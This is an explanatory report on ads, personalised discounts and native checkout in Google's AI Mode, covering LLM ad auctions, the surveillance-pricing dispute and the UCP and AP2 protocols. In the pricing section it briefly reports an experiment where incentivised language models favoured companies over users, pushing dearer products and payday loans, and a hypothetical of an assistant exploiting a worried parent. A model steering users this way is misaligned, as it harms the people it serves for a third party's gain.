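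The follow-up question "does the duo need a case?" is ambiguous by itself. "Duo" could mean, for example, the Surface Duo, a folding phone Microsoft once sold. The earlier conversation about foldable phones included Apple's iPhone Duo, which made the meaning clear. Phone cases appeared in both the answer and the ads below it.

Google may not have used the earlier turn to choose the ads, because an ordinary search system could have found one of them from Schwartz's message alone. The message began with "i love iphones" and also contained "duo" and "case". Rijo reports that the ad was titled "Vyrloom Vegan Leather Case for iPhone Duo - Blue Kickstand".

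Google may also have matched the ads to the second answer, as it does in AI Overviews. That answer named Apple's official Duo case, which was enough to find similar products. The earlier turn would then have affected the ads indirectly, because AI Mode had the whole conversation available when it wrote the answer. Or the advertising system may use the conversation directly. Google told advertisers in 2025 that it would match ads to the entire conversation, according to The Keyword, citing the trade magazine Ad Age.

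Google updated the ads after a follow-up question, but all three methods would have produced ads for phone cases, so the session can't show how much of the conversation the advertising system used. A more informative test would be to ask "does it need a case?" after one conversation about the iPhone Duo and another about the Galaxy Z Fold 8. If the ads reliably matched the phone in each conversation, Google would have to be using more than the words of the follow-up. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the system was using the earlier turns or only the latest answer.

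### Two published auction designs

Researchers have published designs for auctioning ads in generated text. Google employees contributed to both designs below, but Google has not said that AI Mode uses either. AI Mode's separate blocks of product cards are closer to traditional ad positions than to what these papers propose.

*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction for ads that are summarised together in one paragraph. Advertisers bid for clicks, and the auction sets how prominent each ad should be, for instance how many words it gets. A language model then writes the summary to match. A separate model predicts how likely people are to click on each ad at a given prominence, and the auction uses these predictions to choose among possible summaries.

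Suppose that two hotels share a summary of 60 words. A click is worth $3 to Hotel A and $2 to Hotel B. For either hotel, the chance of a click is 5% with 15 words, 7% with 30, 9% with 45 and 10% with all 60. Multiplying the chance of a click by its worth gives the expected value each time the summary appears:

| Words for A and B | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 0 | $0.30 | $0.00 | $0.30 |
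| 45 and 15 | $0.27 | $0.10 | **$0.37** |
| 30 and 30 | $0.21 | $0.14 | $0.35 |
| 15 and 45 | $0.15 | $0.18 | $0.33 |
| 0 and 60 | $0.00 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

The auction chooses the split with the highest total value, so A gets 45 words and B gets 15. A standard payment rule for this kind of auction charges each advertiser the amount of value the others lose because of it. Without A, B would have the whole summary, which would be worth $0.20 to it instead of $0.10, so A pays $0.10 per showing, or about $1.11 per click. B's presence reduces A's value by $0.03, so B pays $0.03 per showing, or $0.60 per click. Under this rule, neither hotel can gain by misstating what a click is worth to it, if the click predictions are right.

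Hajiaghayi, Lahaie, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) propose a different method in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They divide the answer into segments, such as paragraphs, and retrieve an ad for each one, much as a search-based model retrieves documents. Each ad's chance of winning a segment is proportional to its bid multiplied by its relevance.

| Seller | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid x relevance | Chance of winning |
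|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 30% |
| B | $2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 60% |
| C | $1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10% |

To pick a winner, the system multiplies each product by a random number, drawn from a distribution that gives each ad the chance of winning shown in the table. The ad with the highest score wins, and its seller pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random numbers. If the random numbers for A, B and C are 1.5, 1 and 2, their scores are 0.9, 1.2 and 0.4. B wins and pays $1.50 per click, because a bid of $1.50 would have given it a score of 0.9, equal to A's. The language model then writes the segment with B's ad in it.

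An auction that always chose the highest product would pick B every time and score 1.2. The random version averages 0.92 in this example because less suitable ads sometimes win, but it gives smaller advertisers some exposure, and the same company doesn't automatically win every paragraph. The paper shows that the rule maximises a measure of welfare that balances efficiency against fairness.

Both papers deal with ads in a single generated text. Follow-up questions complicate the auction, because an ad on the first turn may influence what the user asks next, and therefore which advertisers can compete on the second turn. Anyone designing an auction for full conversations would have to decide whether the first advertiser should pay for that influence.

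### What advertisers can't choose or see

Eligible types of American campaigns enter AI Mode automatically, and advertisers can't opt out of it while staying in the rest of Google Search. Rijo found the same arrangement in the ten countries Google added in October. Google's help page on AI Overviews also said that advertisers couldn't opt out of AI Overviews or buy ads only in them, and Google gave no reason there for either restriction.

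Until the autumn of 2026, advertisers could keep their ads out of AI Mode by using only exact and phrase match keywords, without AI Max. Doing so now keeps their ads off exploratory questions but not direct ones. These keywords had also become less precise in ordinary search. The advertising technology company Smarter Ecommerce examined 383 million ad impressions from online shopping campaigns across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By July 2026, only about 71% of the impressions credited to exact match keywords were truly exact matches, compared with nearly all in the first half of 2025. Advertisers can still block particular terms, but Google applies those blocks narrowly and matches keywords loosely, so a similar question in different words may still trigger the ad.

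Advertisers also can't separate the results of their ads in AI Mode from those in ordinary search. If a shop pays $2 per click for 100 clicks and makes eight sales, its report shows a cost of $25 per sale. If 20 of those clicks came from AI Mode and led to no sales, the shop wasted $40 there and spent $20 per sale in ordinary search. But the report would look the same if AI Mode had produced most of the sales. Advertisers don't get figures for individual turns of a conversation either.

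Google explains the missing figures on its AI Overviews page by saying that its reports focus on what is "most actionable" and that it is still learning how to report on these ads, which are at an early stage. Marvin also said in 2026 that the company was still evaluating what reporting should look like. The early-stage argument was more convincing in 2024, when ads first reached AI Overviews, than in 2026. The usefulness argument is partly circular, because separate figures would be much more actionable if Google let advertisers opt out or set a separate bid.

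Google's search terms report lists the searches behind an advertiser's clicks, but for AI Mode it shows a "best approximation" of what the user meant, which may not be what they typed. The 28-word rug question could, for example, show up as "washable rug". *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports* (Kerhoas, 2026) found no clear shift towards longer queries across more than 400 accounts. AI Mode may have supplied too few clicks to change the totals, but Google's rewording could also produce this result even if many of the clicks came from long questions.

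Shops may get a partial view from a report that Google was piloting in July 2026 in Merchant Center, where shops upload their product feeds. It was open only to selected American accounts, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Merchant Center AI Performance Insights For AI Mode & AI Overviews* (2026). The report measures how visible a shop's products are in AI Mode and AI Overviews, not what the shop gets for its advertising money.

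The lack of separate figures matters most to advertisers deciding whether to turn on AI Max, which would let their ads appear on exploratory questions and in the newest formats. In April 2026, Google said that non-retail advertisers using all of AI Max's features got 7% more conversions, such as sales or sign-ups, on average than those using its search matching alone. Smarter Ecommerce studied more than 250 retail campaigns in 2025 and found that AI Max returned about 35% less per advertising dollar than traditional match types. In a four-month test by Xavier Mantica, a conversion cost $100.37 with AI Max and $43.97 with phrase match. These results cover Google Search as a whole, so AI Max could do better or worse on the long questions in AI Mode.

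## Direct Offers and the dispute over personalised prices

A retailer in Google's Direct Offers pilot can give one shopper in AI Mode a discount and keep its usual price for everyone else. On the day Google announced the pilot in January 2026, a critic accused the company of building a system that would use people's conversations to overcharge them.

### How an offer reaches a shopper

The retailer first enters its offers in an advertising campaign's settings. The pilot worked with Performance Max and standard Shopping campaigns, according to a post by Marvin quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Direct Offers Ads & Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026). Marvin also promised that Google's AI would never "invent" a deal, because it could use only the retailer's verified product feed and uploaded promotional codes. Google later let advertisers set value limits, which its *Direct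 Offers* page describes as a way to keep deals active "without overspending". These limits sound like a cap on the total cost, though the page doesn't define them.

A shopper then asks AI Mode about a product, and Google's model judges whether the person is close to buying and whether to show an offer. The retailer doesn't write rules for this. Marvin said the model considers "shopper intent and market context", and CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered 'Direct Offers' for retailers* describes the use of signals from shoppers' conversations and clicks. In Google's example, a shopper asks a long question about a dining-room rug, which doesn't show whether that person would pay full price.

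If Google uses the model to decide that an offer should be shown, it matches one to the product and displays it. At first these deals appeared only in the product panel, so the shopper had already shown some interest by clicking. The shopper claims the deal by buying at the reduced price. Since May, shoppers have been able to do this without leaving Google if the shop supports UCP checkout.

The first participants were Petco, e.l.f. Cosmetics, Samsonite, Rugs USA and merchants using Shopify. By May, Google was also naming Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal. The pilot changed a good deal over the year:

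| Announced | Change | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Discounts in the product panel | Pilot |
| February | Loyalty benefits and product bundles | Planned |
| May | Offers in the AI Mode answer itself | Expansion under way |
| May | Checkout on Google for UCP merchants | Added |
| May | Bundles that Gemini puts together | Coming soon |
| May | Travel offers from partners such as Booking and Expedia | Coming soon |
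| October | A Direct Offer asset, or ad component, in Google Ads | Test |

Adegbola (2026), in *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions*, reported the October test.

Gemini has the most freedom with bundles. A retailer supplies discounts, giveaways and local coupons, lists the eligible products and sets some limits, and Gemini builds a deal for each search. Someone looking for a suitcase might get a single price for the suitcase and a set of packing cubes. Marvin's promise still holds in a narrow sense, since every part of the deal comes from the retailer, but a customer may see a combination that nobody at the shop has reviewed.

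### When a discount pays for itself

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an item sells for $100 and costs the retailer $60. A sale at full price makes $40, and a sale at 20% off makes $20. Google shows the discount to 100 shoppers, ten of whom would have bought the item anyway. Ignoring what the retailer pays Google, the result depends on how many extra people buy:

| | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
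|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 10 at $100 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Offer brings 5 extra buyers | 15 at $80 | $1,200 | $300 |
| Offer brings 10 extra buyers | 20 at $80 | $1,600 | $400 |
| Offer brings 15 extra buyers | 25 at $80 | $2,000 | $500 |

The retailer gives up $200 in total by taking $20 off for each of the ten people who would have paid full price. Each extra buyer brings in $20 of profit, so the retailer needs ten of them to make up the loss. With only five, profit falls by a quarter but revenue rises by 20%, so a retailer that looked only at sales would think the offer was working.

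The break-even point depends heavily on the margin. If *m* is the profit on a full-price sale and *d* is the discount, the retailer needs *d* / (*m* − *d*) extra buyers for each person who would have bought anyway. With $20 off a $100 item, a retailer whose cost is $40 needs one extra buyer for every two who would have bought anyway, while one whose cost is $70 needs four. At a cost of $80, the discounted sale makes no profit, so the offer can make money only if the new customers come back.

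Better targeting would change these figures. If Google's model could identify the ten full-price buyers and hide the offer from them, even five extra sales would raise profit to $500. That requires predicting who will buy *only* with a discount, not just who will buy. Google describes the audience as shoppers who are "ready to buy", many of whom presumably need no discount. Marvin did say that the aim was "incremental conversions", meaning sales that would not otherwise have happened. A simple test would be to withhold the offer from a random half of eligible shoppers and compare the profit from each half, but Google's announcements include no results from such a test.

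Advertisers raised concerns about Direct Offers early on. Search Engine Journal's *PPC Pulse* quotes Mark Preston, of the agency Herd, who asked how much control advertisers would have over the discount and whether Google could take margins and stock into account. Heidi Sturrock, of OMG Commerce, asked what reports advertisers would get.

Shoppers can also find discounts without waiting for Google to offer them one. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google, ChatGPT & Others With Coupon Codes Directly In The AI Answers* that by November, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were giving promotional codes to people who asked for them. A "special" 20% discount in AI Mode won't persuade shoppers who have already found a public code for the same amount.

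### What the critics alleged

Lindsay Owens runs the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy think tank in Washington. On 11 January, Owens wrote on X that Google's plans included "personalized upselling", which Owens explained as "Analyzing your chat data and using it to overcharge you". Shopifreaks' *Google denies that it will use Universal Commerce Protocol for "surveillance pricing"* (2026) reproduces the post and summarises a longer argument in six steps. In that argument, retailers share purchase histories with Google after a single general consent, the companies use the data to personalise offers and raise prices, and Direct Offers makes shoppers less sensitive to price.

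Google answered on X a day or two later and called the claims about pricing inaccurate. It made three points:

- Merchants may not show a higher price on Google than on their own sites.
- "Upselling" means showing people additional premium products, and the user decides what to buy.
- Direct Offers can lower a price or add something like free shipping, but "cannot be used to raise prices".

On 3 February, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, sent Pichai a letter with twelve questions. She asked what data Google and retailers would exchange, whether different people would see different prices, and how users could opt out of upselling. She also raised the possibility of Google using health or financial information to persuade vulnerable people to spend more. Warren wanted answers by 17 February, but Google doesn't appear to have published any.

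### Checking the claims against the documents

The phrase that alarmed Owens comes from the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Roadmap*, a list of planned features. One of them would let businesses provide "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context". The roadmap doesn't define "user context", and the item doesn't mention prices. The feature remained a plan after others, such as cart building, had become part of the protocol, and the roadmap is explicitly not a commitment to deliver anything.

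Owens was right that Google and its partners planned personalised upselling, but the document doesn't support the claim that this meant charging more for the same product. PPC Land reported that when an advertising specialist defended upselling on X, Owens replied that the "proposed eventual capabilities" seemed to go further. This prediction about later versions is easier to defend than the claim in the original post. Owens also named Lowe's, Michael's and Reebok as participants in "the pilot", but according to Srinivasan's January announcement, those three had joined Business Agent, a chat assistant that answers questions in a brand's voice, rather than Direct Offers.

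Google defines upselling in the ordinary way. *Big Tech's AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for 'Surveillance Pricing' Laws* (Swant, 2026) reports that Megan Gray, a former Federal Trade Commission lawyer who has criticised Google's ad labels, also distinguished upselling from surveillance pricing. But Google's reply left out the word "personalized". A shop assistant can upsell by pointing every customer to the premium model, but one who has read a customer's messages and knows which worry to mention has a considerable advantage in doing so.

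Google already had a policy of suspending merchants that changed their prices at checkout, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Prohibit Showing Different Prices In Search/AI Mode vs Website* (2026) pointed out. The price rule does rule out the simplest version of the accusation, in which a shop charges $120 in AI Mode for something that costs $100 on its own site.

A rule that compares Google's price with the shop's is less useful against a retailer that starts from a higher regular price, because the comparison can't show whether the shop's own price is fair, or even whether it is the same for everyone. Suppose a shop raises its price everywhere from $100 to $125 and then gives selected shoppers 20% off. Those shoppers still pay $100, and everyone else pays $125. No price on Google exceeds the price on the site, and every personal offer is a discount. Competition would limit this,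 because AI Mode may list a rival's cheaper product beside the $125 one. There is no evidence that anyone in the pilot has tried it.

In her letter, Warren wrongly says that Google "has admitted" it will use sensitive data to help retailers upsell. She cites Google's post on X, in which the company defends upselling but doesn't mention sensitive data. In the press release *Warren Sounds the Alarm on Google's New AI Shopping Partnerships*, Warren's office (2026) repeated the claim and added that businesses would present individual offers based on people's Google account data, which Google had not said either.

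Warren's objection about consent was stronger. The letter quotes the UCP documentation's instruction that certain choices about access "should be hidden in the consent screen shown to the user". A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that this only groups actions such as creating, updating and cancelling an order, so people needn't approve each one separately. That is a reasonable explanation, but someone who wants an assistant to look up an order without being able to cancel it would want those permissions to be separate.

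### Discounts, prices and recommendations

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three practices as one. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in August, Owens (2026), in *Your Data, Their Profit*, defined surveillance pricing as charging people different prices for the same item based on personal data. The testimony includes examples from other companies that help to separate the three:

| Practice | What varies between shoppers | Example outside Google | Evidence in AI Mode |
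|---|---|---|---|
| Personal discount | Who gets a reduction from the regular price | Targeted coupons | In use, through Direct Offers |
| Personal price | The regular price itself | Tinder charged people over 30 more for a subscription | No documented case |
| Recommendation of a dearer product | Which products people see | Orbitz showed Mac users more expensive hotels | Personalised upselling planned; no documented case |

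Google told Swant that Direct Offers provides discounts "rather than different prices", in Swant's paraphrase. The distinction makes little difference to shoppers, since one could still pay $80 and another $100 for the same item. Whether the discount counts as surveillance pricing under Owens's definition depends on the data used to make the offer. An offer based only on the shopper's current question is a milder case than one based on years of searches and purchases. Swant notes that Google did not detail the data it uses or how it would explain its decisions to shoppers.

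Shoppers can be charged different prices without the use of personal data. Google also offers retailers a feature for Shopping ads that adjusts discounts several times a day. A shop with a $100 product and a minimum price of $70 lets Google choose a price from $70 to $95. Only people who click the ad see the discounted price, so two people can pay different amounts at the same moment. Google's *About automated discounts* lists demand, season, costs and past sales among the inputs, but not information about the individual shopper.

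In one of Owens's hypothetical examples, the parent of a feverish child asks Gemini to order a thermometer and medicine. The assistant detects the urgency and charges more. Google's rule would forbid this if the price exceeded the one on the shop's site, but a discount system could produce a similar result without breaking the rule. Suppose the thermometer costs $15 and some shoppers get 20% off. The worried parent will buy it regardless, so a model that maximised the shop's profit would withhold the discount. The parent would pay $15 while a less anxious shopper paid $12. The assistant could also recommend a $45 thermometer, which the rule wouldn't prevent because it applies only to the price of each product.

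Owens doubts that shoppers can rely on the rule, because Google both sets it and earns its money from the retailers it binds. This is a reasonable concern about enforcement, but it doesn't show that retailers have broken the rule. Individual shoppers would struggle to detect violations because they see only their own prices. A researcher could look for them more effectively by asking AI Mode the same question from many accounts with different histories and recording the prices, offers and products each one gets.

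On steering, Owens cites an experiment in which researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton gave language models commercial incentives. According to Owens, the models consistently put the company ahead of the user, recommending more expensive products and even payday loans. The experiment is good evidence that models can behave this way, but it did not test AI Mode. Owens also cites Walmart, where shoppers who use its assistant, Sparky, spend about 35% more than those who don't. Using Sparky may lead people to spend more, or people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it.

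## How checkout inside AI Mode works

If a product in AI Mode has a "Buy" button, a shopper can pay for it with Google Pay without opening the shop's website. Google's system shows the product and collects the address and payment details. The shop's system works out the total, takes the money and creates the order. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) defines the messages the two systems exchange.

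Without a shared protocol, engineers would have to connect every assistant to every shop separately. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) repeats an example from Google's engineers in which 50 assistants and 50 retailers need 2,500 connections. With UCP, each of those 100 companies builds its own side once.

UCP is free for anyone to use, and Google doesn't govern it alone. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined its Tech Council in April 2026, alongside Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. Amazon's decision to join was a surprise because it had blocked Google's crawlers eight months earlier. Neither joining the council nor adopting the protocol is enough to put a company's goods in AI Mode, because Google still chooses which shops get the checkout button.

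### What the shop sets up first

A shop has to build the technical connection, fill in an interest form and wait for Google to select it, according to Rijo (2026) in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*. In October 2026 Google began giving some American shops a "UCP integration hub" inside Merchant Center, where they can test the connection before real customers use it. Google doesn't say on its pages how many shops it has let in.

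The shop must also add information to its product feed. Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* requires a return policy that states the cost and time limit and links to the full terms, plus at least one way to contact customer service. The shop marks each product that people may buy on Google, and products without that mark get no button.

Next, the shop publishes a profile at a fixed address on its website, ending in `/.well-known/ucp`. The profile lists the functions the shop supports, such as checkout, delivery options and discount codes, and the payment methods it accepts. Google has its own profile and links to it in its checkout requests. The shop compares the two profiles and uses what they have in common, a rule that UCP (2026) calls "server-selects". For example, if a shop supports loyalty points but the assistant doesn't, the sale can go ahead without them.

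The same comparison determines which version of the protocol to use. As of September 2026, the latest published specification was dated 25 August, while Google's checkout guide described the 8 April version. A shop that supports both versions can sell through an assistant that supports only the older one.

UCP also guards against impostors by including in each function's name the web domain of whoever defined it. An assistant must reject a definition that comes from any other domain. This proves where the definition came from, but not that the shop is honest.

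### One order, message by message

Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation* follows an order for a pair of running shoes at $100 and a T-shirt at $25. The shopper clicks "Buy now" on a product, or "Checkout on Google" in a cart. Google then asks the shop to open a checkout session, a temporary record of the order. With simpler field names than the real ones, the request looks like this:

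```json
{
  "items": [
    {"product": "running-shoes", "quantity": 1},
    {"product": "t-shirt", "quantity": 1}
  ],
  "deliver_to": "Sunnyvale, CA 94089"
}
```

Google sends only the city, state and ZIP code at this stage, which is enough for the shop to estimate shipping and tax. The shop answers with a price:

```json
{
  "session": "abc123",
  "status": "incomplete",
  "subtotal": 12500,
  "fees": 549,
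  "shipping": 500,
  "estimated_tax": 1050,
  "total": 14599,
  "still_needed": ["buyer's name", "full address"]
}
```

The amounts are in cents, so the total is $145.99. Whole numbers avoid the small rounding errors that computers can make with decimals.

In Google's example, the shopper then changes the delivery address to Mountain View. Google sends the new location, and the shop raises shipping to $6.00 and tax to $11.20, which brings the total to $147.69. The shop also offers express delivery for $16.00.

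| Step | Trigger | Google sends | The shop returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Click on "Buy now" | Products, quantities, rough location | Session number and first total, $145.99 |
| Update | New delivery address | New location | New total, $147.69 |
| Final details | Click on "Pay with GPay" | Name, email, phone number, full address | Final total and "ready for complete" |
| Complete | The shop's "ready" reply | Payment token, billing address, fraud signals | Order number and a link to the order |

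Google can also cancel the session or ask for its current state at any time.

The shop gets the full street address only after the shopper clicks to pay, and it then recalculates tax and shipping. The total stays the same in the example, but Google's guide doesn't say whether the shopper has to approve a changed total.

The shop calculates the tax and Google displays it. A Canadian shop can list federal and provincial taxes separately, so a $100 purchase in Quebec would show $5.00 in federal tax and $9.98 in provincial tax. In countries where displayed prices already include tax, the shop includes the tax in the subtotal and leaves out the separate line.

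Discounts are negative amounts in the same list. In a demonstration that Rijo describes, a flower shop prices a bouquet at $35.00, accepts a code for 10% off, and returns a new total of $31.50. The shop's system also has to recognise any discount the shopper has seen in Direct Offers, because only that system calculates the total.

According to *Native checkout*, an earlier Google guide, an AI agent may help the shopper fill the order but then hands over to an ordinary Google payment screen. No language model handles the payment, so a model could recommend the wrong product but couldn't invent a price for it at checkout.

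The UCP document *Checkout Capability* requires the shop to send a confirmation email after taking the payment. The shop also sends Google updates on the order, which the shopper can follow under "My orders" on Google's site as the status changes from processing to shipped to delivered.

### How the card payment works

The shopper pays with a card saved in Google Wallet. Google encrypts the card details in a payment token and sends the token to the shop, which passes it to its payment processor. The processor decrypts the token and charges the card.

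Shops don't have to handle card numbers. According to UCP's *Checkout Capability*, they don't need certification under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, to take cards this way. They also don't need to offer Google Pay on their own websites, but their payment processor must be able to read Google's tokens.

In other settings, Google Pay can replace the card number with one tied to the customer's phone and add a one-time code. UCP checkout on Google uses only the ordinary card number, as Google and the payment company Checkout.com (in *Accept a payment via Google AI*) both note. The shop therefore gets weaker evidence that the cardholder made the purchase.

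Google sends the shop some information to help the shop check for fraud. This includes the buyer's IP address, a code that identifies the buyer, and fields for the results of checks on the billing address and the card's security code. The shop can refuse the order. If it accepts a stolen card, it would normally lose the money, as it would on its own website.

The shop also has to make sure an order comes from Google, because anyone can copy the labels on Google's messages. Google recommends checking its security certificates or digital signatures. Google changes its signing keys regularly, so a shop that keeps an old key for more than a day may reject real orders.

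### When the buyer has to visit the shop's page

Google can fix many checkout problems on its own screen. If the shop needs an email address or can't deliver to the address given, it marks the problem as recoverable, and Google asks the shopper for the missing or corrected information. If the shop doesn't mark the problem as recoverable, the shopper gets an error screen and can't finish the purchase.

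For other problems, the shop returns the status "requires escalation" and a link to its own site, where the shopper continues. Under UCP, this happens in two cases. In the first, the shop needs information that its system can't collect through the protocol, such as the rider's height for a bicycle order. In the second, the order is complete but the shop's policy or the law requires the buyer to approve it in person, perhaps because it is very expensive or the customer's first.

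Shops can also use cart transfer, where Google fills a cart on the shop's website and the shopper pays there. Google's preview of a cart shows both options, with "Buy now" above a button for the retailer's site. Once a shop supports cart transfer, Google includes all its eligible products unless the shop excludes them, but the shop must opt each product in to checkout on Google.

A few approved merchants can use a third method, embedded checkout, which shows the merchant's own payment page inside Google's. Google intends it for merchants with unusual branding or complicated orders.

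### Who is responsible, and who receives the data

The shop remains the merchant of record, so its terms and conditions cover the sale and the shopper must accept them during checkout. The shop also checks stock, collects tax, delivers the goods and pays refunds. Google supplies the product page, the payment screen and the saved card and address.

| Information | What the shop receives | What Google has |
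|---|---|---|
| Location | City, state and ZIP code when checkout starts | The address saved in the user's account |
| Name, email, phone, full address | After the shopper clicks to pay | Saved details and anything entered at checkout |
| Card | A token for its payment processor | The card saved in Google Wallet |
| Order | The full record | The details shown in "My orders" |
| AI Mode conversation | Only the language, in Google's example messages | The conversation itself |
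| Store account and loyalty points | Its own customer records | Access if the shopper links the accounts |

Google tells shops that they keep "full ownership" of their customer relationships and data. They get the buyer's name, address and purchase details, and may send the buyer advertising under the usual privacy and consent rules. But they get less than they would from a sale on their own site, where they could also see what else the customer looked at and suggest something to go with the purchase.

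Checkout inside AI Mode could change what a shop can afford to spend on advertising. In Search Engine Journal's example, a shop spends $30 on Google Ads to win a customer who buys a $50 product. The sale may be worthwhile if the customer later buys more, but not if the shop has fewer chances to sell to them again.

Google learns what people bought as well as what they clicked. It keeps the order details indefinitely unless the user asks it to delete them. Google doesn't say in its answers to developers' questions whether it uses those records to choose ads.

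Linking a store account lets the shopper get member prices and loyalty points. It also gives Google permission to manage checkout sessions and read order data. Shoppers can review and change their linked accounts in their Google settings.

Google doesn't appear to charge a fee for these sales. Its merchant guides list no commission, and Hospitality Today's *Placement, not commission* (2026) reported in May that Google takes no cut. The January announcement left out the fee structure. The shop still pays its card processor, and it pays Google for the click if the customer came through an ad.

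The button can also appear on free listings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026) reports that Clark saw it on one of Wayfair's in February. Google wouldn't earn a commission or a click payment on a sale from a listing like that. Google says that offering checkout doesn't improve a product's ranking, although a visible "Buy" button may itself attract more customers.

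### AP2 and signed proof of what the buyer wanted

In an ordinary AI Mode purchase, the shopper sees the order and clicks to pay. If an AI agent bought something while the shopper was asleep, there would be no click, so the shop and the bank would need other evidence that the shopper had agreed. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide that evidence.

AP2 uses digital signatures, which let others check who approved a document and whether anyone has changed it since. The evidence consists of two signed records called mandates:

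- The checkout mandate contains the terms of the order and protects the shop.
- The payment mandate authorises the payment and protects the buyer's money.

UCP sets out how the checkout and payment mandates fit into a purchase. The shop first signs its terms, including the total. The checkout mandate contains those terms and the shop's signature, and the buyer's side signs the whole mandate. Neither side can then change the price without invalidating a signature. The payment mandate goes in the field that would otherwise hold the ordinary payment token.

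Suppose the signed total for the shoes and T-shirt is $147.69 and the shop charges $180. The buyer can prove the lower price by showing the card company the mandate. If the shop charges $147.69 and the buyer later claims to have agreed to only $120, the shop can use the same record as evidence. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also provides for receipts for the order and the payment.

AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents signed proof as protection against an agent that "hallucinates" and buys the wrong thing. This protection works best when the user has approved an exact product and price. If the user only asked for running shoes under $150, a signed record could prove that the agent stayed within the budget, but not that the shoes were suitable for running.

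AI Mode purchases could use AP2, but ordinary ones don't need it. UCP requires the buyer to finish the order by hand in a trusted interface unless both sides support AP2 mandates. Clicking "Pay with GPay" meets that requirement. Google's checkout guide uses a Google Pay token and includes no mandate. According to the AP2 site, merchants should use UCP for sales in AI Mode and add AP2 if they plan for agents to buy when the user is absent. Google also describes AP2 as useful for "future scenarios".

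In May 2026, Google named AP2 alongside UCP as a foundation of its new shopping cart. Google also still offers agentic checkout, a feature from November 2025 in which an agent makes the purchase. Agentic checkout cancels the purchase if the price goes up. It doesn't accept promotional codes or loyalty rewards, both of which UCP can support.

### Where a purchase can go wrong

AI Mode shows products from the shop's feed, which may be hours old, so an item may have sold out by the time someone clicks "Buy now". Google leaves the stock check to the shop, which must return an error if the item runs out at any point during checkout. If that happens, the shopper shouldn't lose any money. Prices in the feed can also go out of date, so Google advises shops to send updates as they happen.

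Sending the wrong size or colour is a more annoying mistake, because it may go unnoticed until the parcel arrives. Google builds the size and colour menu from the shop's data and uses a product number to tell the shop what to send. If the feed and the checkout system use different numbers, the shop has to supply a list that matches them. Because of an error in that list, a customer who orders a medium blue T-shirt could receive a small red one. Google may also hide the button if the size and colour data is incomplete.

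Many products aren't eligible at all. Google excludes:

- subscriptions and products that require a payment plan set by the shop
- engraved or otherwise personalised goods
- used, refurbished and final-sale items
- pre-orders, rentals and most services
- products that need freight delivery, installation or an extra contract
- alcohol, tobacco, medicines and weapons

Because of these exclusions, many of the distinctive products at the first two shops, Etsy and Wayfair, probably can't have the button. Etsy is known for personalised and vintage goods, and Wayfair sells plenty of furniture too big for an ordinary parcel.

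The first version of checkout handled one item at a time, but Google's current guide allows several from the same shop. A cart with products from different shops is harder to handle, because each shop has its own delivery charges and return policy. Google can put the products on one screen, but each shop still has to price and fulfil its own part of the order.

A connection can also fail after the shopper has clicked to pay. Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, which covers the same kind of checkout in the Gemini app, tells users who see "Something went wrong" to check "My orders" and then their email. If the order is in neither, the shop didn't receive it. It is sensible to wait a few minutes before trying again, because the confirmation may be slow and a second attempt could create a duplicate order. In the flower-shop demonstration, the assistant attaches a unique key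 to its request so that the shop can recognise a repeated request, but this wouldn't stop a shopper from placing a new order.

The shop is responsible for returns, late parcels and wrong items, and Google sends shoppers there for help. Deleting an order from "My orders" only removes it from the list, so the shop will still send the goods.

### Which promises Google has kept

Checkout at Target and Walmart probably did not start on 11 January 2026, the date given in Rijo's explainer. Google still described both as "coming soon" a month later, when Etsy and Wayfair went live.

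On 20 May, Google promised a longer list of additions in *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), including more countries, hotels, food delivery, pay-later options and Universal Cart, which keeps products from different retailers in one place. Google had planned to launch the cart in the summer. Constantin's *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (2026) reports that it launched in mid-October, with Target, Walmart, Nike, Sephora and Shopify sellers among the participants.

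| Promise | When Google made it | Position in early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout with US retailers | January, "soon" | Began with Etsy and Wayfair on 11 February | Kept |
| Shopify, Target and Walmart | February, "coming soon" | All taking part by October | Kept |
| PayPal | January | No confirmed start | Unknown |
| Universal Cart in the US | May, for the summer | Launched in mid-October | Late |
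| Canada | May, "in the coming months" | Launched by 4 November | Kept |
| Australia | May, "in the coming months" | On Google's help page by 1 December | Kept |
| United Kingdom | May, "later" | Mentioned on the help page, but no confirmed launch | Unknown |
| Hotel booking in AI Mode | May, "in the coming months" | Waiting list in August; no confirmed launch | Unknown |
| Food delivery through Google Maps | May, "in the coming months" | Waiting list in August; no confirmed launch | Unknown |
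| Affirm and Klarna | May, "soon" | Pay-later available for some purchases; providers not confirmed | Partly kept |

Some of these promises only loosely count as kept, because Google rarely set a date. Canadians waited more than five months after the May announcement for direct checkout. *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) reports that they can now buy from lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, Simons and some Shopify merchants. *Google expands AI-powered shopping and direct checkout to Canadian consumers* (Toneguzzi, 2026) reports that wider access for Canadian retailers is due in 2027.

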